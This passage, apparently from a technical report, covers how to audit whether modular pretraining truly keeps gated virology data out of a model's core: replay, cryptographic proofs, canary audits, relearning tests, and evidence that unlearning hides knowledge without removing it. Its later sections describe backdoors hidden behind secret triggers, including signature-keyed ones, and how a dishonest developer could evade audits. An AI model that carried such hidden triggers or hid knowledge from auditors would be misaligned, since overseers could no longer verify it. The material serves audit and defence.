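A swap can also miss a leak. Suppose the program gives the core's optimiser a gradient of zero on the gated batch but still lets it take a step. The memory falls to −0.5 and a moves to 1.5. The last batch then lowers a to 1.25, whatever the gated text contained. Both runs therefore end at 1.25, but a run without any gated batch ends at 1.5. A complete test needs this third run, because data independence must also hold when the set of gated data is empty.

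If the arithmetic is deterministic and nothing else changed, a single differing bit disproves data independence, but it doesn't show that the core learned any virology. The difference could come from gradient clipping, for example, which passes on very little information.

Matching cores are weaker evidence than differing ones, since they show only that these particular texts made no difference with these random choices. Clipping affects the core only when a gradient is large enough, so swapping one ordinary virology paper for another might leave the core unchanged when a stranger text would change it. A tester should therefore include extreme cases, such as random characters or one word repeated thousands of times. No number of swaps can cover every possible gated text. The proof by induction covers them all for the written procedure, and swaps can reveal places where the code departs from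 that procedure.

The test need not take much computation. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, about one training step in 31 used gated text. A trial of 1,000 steps would therefore include about 30 batches of gated text, and two such trials would take less than 9 per cent of the computation for the full run. Only code that rarely runs, such as the code that resumes training after a crash, would need longer trials.

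GRAM, as Roland and colleagues trained it, would fail this test almost immediately, because about half of its gated batches update the core by design. The test is informative only for methods that are supposed to be exact, such as a frozen core or GRAM with both probabilities set to 0. The test follows from the definitions, and none of the papers on modular pretraining seems to report it.

### When identical runs differ

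Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the numbers it can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the software often tests the speed of several methods just before a calculation and picks the fastest. The order can therefore change from run to run, so training twice on identical data can give different parameters.

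In a careless data-swap test, this would look like a leak. The tester should first train twice on the same gated text. A difference after the swap is evidence of a leak only if those two runs match exactly.

Suliman and colleagues found that turning off the automatic choice of method made repeated steps match exactly on the same type of GPU, but differences of about 10⁻⁶ remained between two types. Their networks were small, but exact repetition is also possible with much larger ones. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training existing language models on a single GPU with deterministic settings, then repeated the training from its log. For the largest, Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimiser's state matched. X did not test training on several GPUs at once, which larger runs require. Even the 800-million-parameter GRAM model was trained on eight processors.

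How a tester removes data can also change the trained parameters. X replaced each deleted example with a dummy that had no weight in the loss, so every batch kept its shape. Dropping the examples or repacking the rest into new batches gave different parameters in all four tests on a smaller model, even though the remaining data were the same. The run without gated text should therefore keep the original contents, order and random seeds of the core batches.

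If training can't be repeated exactly, a tester can compare the usual distance between runs on the same gated text with the distance after that text is swapped. This takes many runs and misses any leak smaller than the noise. The size of the final difference also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the leak, because small differences can grow during training. Deterministic trials may use different GPU routines from the real run, in which case matching results don't show whether the real run's faster routines have a fault.

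### Checks inside a single run

Some checks need only one run. The program can compare the core's parameters, gradient totals and optimiser memory before and after each gated batch, and stop if any of them has changed. In the leaking example above, checking the gradient or the optimiser memory would detect the leak, but checking only the parameter would not.

All three checks miss a leak through the forward pass of a core batch, because nothing goes wrong during the gated batch. Tracing can catch this leak. The program marks every value that comes from gated text, along with anything it computes from a marked value. In the toy model, the gated batch marks b. If the module is on for the next core batch, the mark spreads to the prediction a + b, then to the error, the gradient and finally a. If the module is off, a stays unmarked. Tracing would also catch shared clipping, because the factor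 that shrinks the core's gradient depends on the total gradient length, which includes the module's marked gradient.

One traced run covers every gated text that would take the program through the same steps, whereas a swap covers only the texts the tester tried. But the trace has to follow decisions as well as numbers. For example, if the program skips a batch whenever the virology loss is too high, the trace has to mark everything that depends on that decision.

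Tracing can also raise false alarms. If the program blocks a gradient by multiplying it by zero, tracing still marks the result as coming from gated text, although it is normally just zero. The alarm is sometimes justified, because a gated gradient can overflow to infinity. In floating-point arithmetic, infinity times zero gives a special value called "not a number", which would ruin the core. It is safer not to compute the blocked gradient at all.

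If an engineer looks at virology scores and then picks the core's step size, a trace of the program can't show that influence. Finding it requires a record of how people made such choices. Published methods include separate optimisers and blocked gradients, and ordinary software testing can check that they work. The definitions suggest both a full trace of gated data through a pretraining run and the data-swap test, but nobody seems to have published either.

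### Replaying the real run

The data-swap test examines trial runs, but checking the core that a company will release requires going back to the run that produced it. If the core is exactly isolated, an auditor can do this without any gated text, so the company never has to hand over dangerous virology papers. The auditor loads a checkpoint, leaves out the modules and the gated batches, trains on the logged core batches, and compares the resulting core with the one in the next checkpoint. With deterministic arithmetic, the two must match exactly.

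The definitions only imply this use of replay, but X describes most of the tools it needs, which were built to delete examples from a trained model. The system keeps 32 bytes for each small batch, including its random seed and step size, along with a list of the examples in it. For Pythia 2.8B, the whole log was 0.037 per cent of the size of one checkpoint. When X deleted a random 5 per cent of the examples and replayed the run, the result exactly matched a separately executed reference run. Such a replay is meant to change an ordinary model, but replaying an isolated core's training without any of the gated examples must reproduce the original core.

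The replay took 52 minutes and the original training 53, so checking a whole run takes about as long as training. X also points out that the replay and the reference run shared most of their code, so a bug in the shared code would go unnoticed. The log includes hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits a file, but these don't help if a dishonest company controls both the files and the hashes. The company should give the hashes to someone else before training ends.

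If the core is frozen, the company can use a hash in an even simpler way, by publishing the core's hash before training on any gated text. Anyone with the released weights can later confirm that the core hasn't changed since then, but not what it was trained on before.

An auditor who cannot replay the whole run can replay randomly chosen segments. Suppose a run of 23,500 steps has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes 235 segments, and the auditor replays 10 of them. If the core received undisclosed updates from gated text in 47 segments, the auditor has about a 90 per cent chance of replaying at least one of those. If it received them in only one segment, the chance is 4 per cent.

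*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines such spot checks with tests that need less compute. It also makes forging harder by requiring the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes the order completely. A developer therefore can't quietly swap a few batches after training.

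Another test uses the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text the developer lists for the preceding segment, the log is probably false. In the main experiments, on a model with 124 million parameters, the new tests used 1 per cent of the data and required about 1.3 per cent as much computation as training, not counting any replay.

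These tests are weakest at detecting hidden extra text, which is the case that matters most for gated knowledge. The auditor cannot look for signs of memorised text without knowing what the text is. When Choi and colleagues secretly added program code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment's data, replaying that segment did reveal the addition. But they describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of robustness, and they concede that a modest amount of text in a few segments would escape detection. A handful of virology papers in a large core dataset would be such an addition.

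An auditor with different hardware has to allow for rounding differences, which gives a forger some room to deviate undetected. If the allowance is too small, honest developers fail the audit. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, an auditor allows 10⁻⁸ based on tests on one type of GPU, but an honest run on another type can differ by 10⁻⁶. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, try to remove the need for an allowance. The developer and auditor both calculate in higher precision and then round. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it in opposite directions, the developer logs the direction and the auditor rounds the same way.

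### Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and own suitable hardware. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both requirements. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the developer to particular data and weights. The developer then produces a proof that a stated calculation on them gave a stated result. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without seeing the data or the weights.

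Producing the proof is very slow, because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collect the costs of existing systems, including these:

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
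| VeriLoRA | One step of training a low-rank adapter | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

At Kaizen's rate, proving 23,500 training steps would take about 240 days for a model roughly an eightieth the size of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model. Adapter proofs can handle much larger models because most of the weights stay fixed, but each step still takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof that a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. Such proofs could show that a virology adapter was trained on top of a particular frozen core, but not how the core was trained, which data independence depends on.

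Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training run by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. An auditor could use this to confirm that an ablated model predicts virology text poorly, without seeing the weights. The cryptographic proof tests the model's knowledge rather than its training history, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

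Special hardware that certifies which program it ran is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but according to Xia and colleagues, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the system's design. For a large pretraining run today, an outsider's realistic options are using this kind of hardware and replaying selected segments.

Even a complete proof of training would not rule out forgery. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could first find forged batches, then do the training calculation on them honestly and prove that it was done correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of finding such batches. Deriving the order of the data from the dataset's hash would also make forgery harder.

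## Testing the finished model

Replaying a training run requires the developer's logs and about as much computation as the run itself. Tests on the finished model usually take less computation, and outsiders can do many of them. Most can refute a claim about the model but not establish it, and a test that refutes one claim may have no bearing on another. To refute retrain equivalence, an examiner has to find a trace of the gated data that filtered models lack, even a useless one. Refuting incapability requires getting the model to do the gated task, regardless of where it learned how.

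### Guessing what a model was trained on

A membership inference attack is a way to guess whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict a text better after training on it, so the simplest attack labels a text as training data whenever the model's loss on it is below a threshold. If an attacker who has only the ablated model can tell which virology papers the developer used, the core retains some information about those papers.

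The comparison is fair only if the papers the developer left out resemble the ones it used. WikiMIA, a test set for these attacks, compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff with articles from after it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues explain in *Hubble* that later analyses found attackers could tell the two groups apart from date clues alone. A tester who compared older virology papers with newer ones would have the same problem. The developer can prevent it by choosing at random which texts to include.

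Testers often do this with canaries, unique marker texts that they plant in the training data. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) credits the idea to Carlini and others. A developer could, for example, add the sentence "The Orrin virus has catalogue number 70418" to a gated paper. The number is random, so a filtered model can't deduce it from the core data and can only guess. The misprinted temperature of 14 °C would have worked as an accidental canary.

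In a modular model, the position of a canary determines which route it tests. Canaries in labelled gated text test whether masking and ablation worked, while canaries in gated text with the labels removed test absorption. A frozen core should show no trace of the labelled canaries but would learn the unlabelled ones like any other core text. The developer should also plant some canaries in ordinary core text. If the attack can't find even those in the core, its failure to find the gated ones is only weak evidence that they are absent.

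### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

An (ε, δ) bound limits how well any test can tell ablated models from filtered ones, so a test that does better than the limit refutes the bound. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of ablated models that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of filtered models that it flags. The definition requires

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

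Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If a test flags 5 per cent of ablated models and 1 per cent of filtered ones, and δ is 0.00001, then ε is at least ln(4.999) ≈ 1.6. This would violate a developer's guarantee of ε = 1.

But a tester can only estimate the two rates. Suppose the tester trains 1,000 models of each kind and flags 50 ablated and 10 filtered ones. To be 95 per cent confident overall, the tester must use the low end of the plausible range for the first rate, 3.7 per cent, and the high end for the second, 1.8 per cent. The bound is then about 0.7, which is consistent with the developer's promise of ε = 1. With 10,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound would be about 1.3. With 100 of each, the two ranges overlap, so the test gives no bound above zero.

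Exact retrain equivalence is much easier to refute. It requires the two true rates to be equal, and if they were, a split of 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million times. Results from the same 2,000 models can therefore rule out an exact match without ruling out a fairly strict bound.

Auditors can also overstate ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several thresholds and report the highest bound. A confidence interval that assumes the threshold was chosen in advance is then invalid. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed earlier results and found that uncorrected audits had contradicted true privacy guarantees up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5 to 93 per cent lower.

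One remedy is to choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute the bound on the other. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, the correction would lower the bound from 0.7 to about 0.4 in the example with 1,000 models of each kind.

### Auditing a single training run

Nobody can train thousands of copies of a large language model for an audit. In 2023, Steinke and others showed how to audit a single run by planting many canaries at once. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the method, which a developer could adapt to a modular model like this:

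1. Write a large number of canaries and toss a coin for each. Put only the "heads" canaries in the gated data.
2. Train the model once and delete the module.
3. Give an auditor the ablated model and the full list of canaries. The auditor guesses which ones the developer included, and may abstain on the doubtful ones.
4. Compute a bound on ε from the number of guesses and the number that are right.

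Suppose first that the developer promises an ε for each canary separately, as differential privacy does for each record, with δ = 0. The auditor's guesses can then do no better than a biased coin that is right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If the auditor gets 70 of 100 guesses right, we can be 95 per cent confident that this probability is above 61.5 per cent, and so that ε is at least ln(0.615/0.385) ≈ 0.47.

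The result is much stronger evidence against a promise that covers all the gated data together, which retrain equivalence requires. A filtered model never saw any of the canaries, so an auditor who had only that model would have to guess the coin tosses, with a chance of about 0.00004 of getting at least 70 out of 100 right. By the definition of the bound, the chance with an ablated model is at most e^ε times as large, plus δ. At ε = 7 and with a negligible δ, this is about 4 per cent. The 70 right guesses therefore refute, with 95 per cent confidence, any certificate for the whole topic with an ε of 7 or less and a negligible δ. They also refute exact data independence, under which the core could carry no information about the coin tosses.

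Later work has improved on this method. Mahloujifar and others sort the canaries into sets, include one from each set, and have the auditor guess which. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of image canaries to make them easier to detect. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports bounds close to the true value for several private training methods, including some for which no earlier one-run audit had come close. *Let's Ask Gauss* proves that a canary's total score approaches a normal distribution under private training, and an auditor can use this result to learn more from one run.

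A low audit result still can't show that ε is small. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers trained with known privacy settings. At ε = 1, the lower bounds from all four kinds of canary were close to zero. In one comparison at ε = 10, which is almost no protection, the average bounds were only 0.72 and 0.98. The results also varied a lot from run to run.

### Hubble, and what canaries miss

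Hubble, a set of open language models that Wei and colleagues built to study memorisation, gives a good idea of how sensitive canary tests are. The eight main models come in pairs, one pair for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens of web text). In each pair, the standard model trained on the web text alone, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be added 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that already contained it. The additions made up at most 0.08 per cent of the data.

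Wei and colleagues then ran membership inference attacks on the largest perturbed model, using passages from little-known books. The scores below give the probability that an attack finds a passage the model trained on more suspicious than one it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Copies of the passage in training | Attack based on loss | Min-K%++, generally the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
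| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

This model had no modules or masks and had certainly trained on the passages, yet the attacks could barely detect a passage that appeared once. So a canary that appears once in a GRAM model's gated data might go undetected in the core even if masking did nothing. Before testing the core, the developer should confirm that the attack finds the canary with the module on.

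Timing also affects the result. When Wei and colleagues added the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they added them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread the texts throughout training. Canaries near the end of training are therefore a stricter test. Models also memorised less when the same additions were part of a larger dataset, so the number of copies that is enough in a small trial may not be enough in the full run.

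For a developer worried about a topic, the main weakness of canaries is that they test memory for particular texts. Suppose thousands of gated papers explain in different words how viruses enter cells, and one contains the Orrin catalogue number. The core could learn the mechanism thoroughly without retaining the number, and the audit would not detect it. Conversely, a core that retained 50 catalogue numbers and nothing else would fail retrain equivalence but be useless to an attacker. In Hubble, memorising test questions did not make models better at the task in general. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, the perturbed models did worse on slightly altered versions of questions they had memorised than on questions they had never seen.

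A developer could come closer to testing a topic by inventing one, such as a fictitious family of viruses. Hundreds of gated documents could describe the same made-up facts in different words, and examiners could then question the ablated model about them. Wei and colleagues similarly trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography, and found that the models could recall the personal details even when the wording changed. But an invented topic has no real overlap with the core data, so this would not test how much ordinary biology helps the core absorb real virology.

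Hubble's pairs could also be a template for testing retrain equivalence, with the added texts as the gated data and the standard model as the filtered reference. Wei and colleagues have already used the pairs to test whether three unlearning methods could remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. None succeeded, and each method that moved the model towards the standard one on the first half also damaged its memorization of the second half. Hubble's models have no modules, so a developer would have to train a new version with them to test a modular model. A single pair would also not show how much two filtered models differ from each other.

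### Eliciting what the model can still do

To refute the claim that a model lacks an ability, an examiner has to try to bring the ability out. Prompting is the simplest way, but fine-tuning is a stronger test because a model can fail to answer a prompt just because of how the examiner worded it.

The relearning test comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts of the same kind that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

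The result of such a test depends heavily on a few choices:

- **Data.** With too little text, hidden knowledge may stay hidden. With enough, any model can learn the subject from the beginning. The most informative result is a curve that shows the score at several budgets. The fine-tuning text must also not contain the answers to the test questions, or the examiner will be measuring what the model has just learned.
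- **Learning rate.** This is the step size in fine-tuning. If it is too low, little changes within the budget, and if it is too high, training wrecks the model. The best value can differ between an ablated model and a filtered one, so the examiner should search the same range for both.
- **Stopping rule.** Scores often rise and then fall as a model begins to memorise a small sample. Roland and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, as a sensible attacker would. A fixed number of steps might stop one model before its best point and another after it.

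Choosing the best result creates the same bias as choosing the best threshold in an audit. Suppose an examiner tries 20 equally good settings, and chance moves each score independently by about 2 percentage points. The best score will then be 3 to 4 points too high on average. The examiner should use one group of questions to choose the setting and report the score on another.

The most important choice is the control, a filtered model fine-tuned in the same way as the ablated model. Fine-tuning improves a filtered model too, because it teaches the subject's vocabulary, the style of the questions and some facts. Suppose it raises an ablated model's score from 30 to 46 per cent and a filtered model's from 29 to 44 per cent. Then 15 points of the ablated model's 16-point gain can be explained without any recovery of hidden knowledge. The filtered model's score before fine-tuning also matters,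 because a model can work out some gated facts from other text, as Ghosal and colleagues found with their retrained Wikipedia model.

But the control can't justify a claim that the model is incapable. If the developer had claimed that nobody could raise the score to 45 per cent within this budget, the ablated model's result would disprove it, even though the filtered model came within a point of the same score. The control shows whether the gated training made the model more capable, which doesn't matter to an attacker.

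Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should judge forgetting by how easily a model relearns compared with a retrained model, not by its current score alone. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, they tried to recover one class of image by making limited changes to the models' weights. During recovery, models treated with gradient ascent, or with a correction based on each example's estimated influence, behaved very differently from the retrained model. A model simply fine-tuned on the remaining data behaved similarly to the retrained one.

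### When a low score hides knowledge

Recent work gives several reasons to distrust an unlearned model's low test scores. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests. When the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts, they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That is the highest figure, not the typical rate. Ghosal and colleagues point out that even storing a model's weights at lower precision, which people do to save memory, can bring back information that unlearning had apparently removed.

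In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that unlearned knowledge returns partly because unlearning methods overlook the embeddings. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings as well. This is relevant to GRAM because its embeddings belong to the core, so the virology batches that update the core can also change them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides the clearest evidence on whether models lose the knowledge they are trained to forget. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cyber-security knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

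A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The models were tested on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the cyber-security part of WMDP. When they had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

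The researchers also looked inside the models. Each had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring the earlier behaviour of a few dozen neurons was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Some methods seemed to have trained the model to disrupt its own calculations whenever it processed text about cyber-security. The methods that looked best on the ordinary test were of this kind. With other methods, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it.

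### What the same inspection could show in a modular model

Nobody seems to have published such an inspection of a modular model. Comparing answer probabilities without letters would be an easy and useful check on the multiple-choice scores. The filtered model should be tested the same way, since it may also rank some right answers first.

Switching a few dozen of GRAM's virology neurons back on should bring back some virology, because the developer meant to store it there. This would not show that the core contains any virology, and an attacker who has only the ablated model does not have those neurons. An examiner would have to look for virology in the core's own neurons.

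There is less reason to expect deliberate-looking suppression in the core than in an unlearned model. Unlearning trains a model to give worse answers on a subject, and blocking answers is one way to achieve that. Deleting a module involves no such training. If the core had learned virology from gated batches, it would be more likely to store that knowledge in the ordinary way, and simple tests would have a better chance of finding it. However, a core can also come to depend on its modules during training and do badly without them, even on subjects it has learned. Fine-tuning would help to distinguish this dependence from missing knowledge.

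Comparing neurons is harder in this case. An unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, so each neuron has an earlier version to compare it with. The neurons of a GRAM core and a filtered model trained from different random seeds don't correspond in this way. An examiner would have to compare what their neurons do as a group, for instance by checking whether either model computes the Orrin virus's misprinted temperature in its middle layers.

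Finding that number in the ablated cores and not in the filtered ones would be strong evidence of leakage. Not finding it would be weaker evidence of absence, because facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's (2026) *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that it took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A neuron can also help with unrelated facts. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Such a neuron does not clearly belong to either gated or harmless knowledge.

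### What 300 failures show

If an attack fails in all of 300 trials, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 300 random questions earlier. For n trials that all fail, the limit is roughly 3/n. This assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the attack tends to fail on all the rewordings of a question together, the evidence is closer to 30 trials and the limit is closer to 10 per cent.

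A limit of 1 per cent is also weaker than it sounds, because an attacker who made 500 independent attempts at that rate would have a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5 per cent, an examiner would need about 58,000 failures in a row. Attackers also have to recognise the right answer, which may be difficult for a laboratory method but is easy for a computer exploit, since they can run it to see whether it works.

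More importantly, the limit applies only to the attack that the examiner tried, and no number of failures with that attack limits the success rate of a better one. For many of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, a thousand wrong answers to multiple-choice questions would have given a tight limit, but anyone who compared probabilities instead could still have found the right answers.

### Behaviour that someone hid on purpose

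A dishonest developer could make the search much harder. Shone and Dunlap ran a blind test on 68 small modifications of language models, 58 of which contained a hidden behaviour. One modified model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, identified 40 per cent of the hidden behaviours when it could see only the models' outputs, 61 per cent when it could also exaggerate the changes fine-tuning had made, and 75 per cent when it could read the neurons as well. With the neuron readings, it found the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts.

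Those behaviours were hard to find, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a secret trigger, are practically impossible to find. The paper has two kinds of result, which depend on what the examiner can see.

In one construction, the examiner can run the model on any input and see the output, but cannot see the weights. The dishonest developer adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. If it does, the model gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, the examiner would have to forge a signature, which no efficient program can do if the signature scheme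 is secure. The construction works for any classifier.

The other kind covers an examiner who can also see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. In the main example, the first layer consists of random features and only the next layer is trained. The developer makes the backdoor possible by drawing the features from a slightly different distribution. No efficient program can tell the two distributions apart if a certain problem from lattice-based cryptography is hard.

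These theorems concern behaviour that someone plants deliberately. They do not show that virology papers will leave undetectable knowledge in a core by accident, and nothing in ordinary training would push a model to develop a signature check. The theorems rule out only efficient tests, and they rely on unproved cryptographic assumptions. The result for examiners who can see the weights does not cover large language models.

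They do rule out assurance from prompting alone. A dishonest company could probably adapt the signature check to a language model, so that an ablated version answered virology questions only for someone with the key. No amount of prompting would reveal the virology to anyone without the key, although someone with the weights might still find it. Checks on training can help. The construction with random features requires the developer to choose the features dishonestly, which would be difficult if the random seed had to come from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose.

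### What each result can refute

| Claim | Result that refutes it | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Data independence | The core changes in an exact data-swap test, or an auditor identifies randomly planted gated canaries better than chance | These texts did not change the core, or left no trace that this attack could detect |
| Exact retrain equivalence | A test flags ablated models reliably more often than filtered ones | This test could not separate the models in this number of runs |
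| Retrain equivalence with a stated ε and δ | The audit's lower bound, corrected for any choice of threshold, is above the stated ε | The audit found no violation, but the true ε may still be higher than stated |
| Retrain equivalence within a margin on a chosen score | The whole confidence interval for the difference lies outside the margin | If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the models match on this score, but perhaps not on others |
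| Incapability | One method within the budget reliably reaches the stated score | The methods tried did not work, but a better one might |
| No more capable than a filtered model | The same elicitation reliably gives the ablated model a higher score | The gated data gave no measurable advantage at this budget, but both models may still be dangerous |
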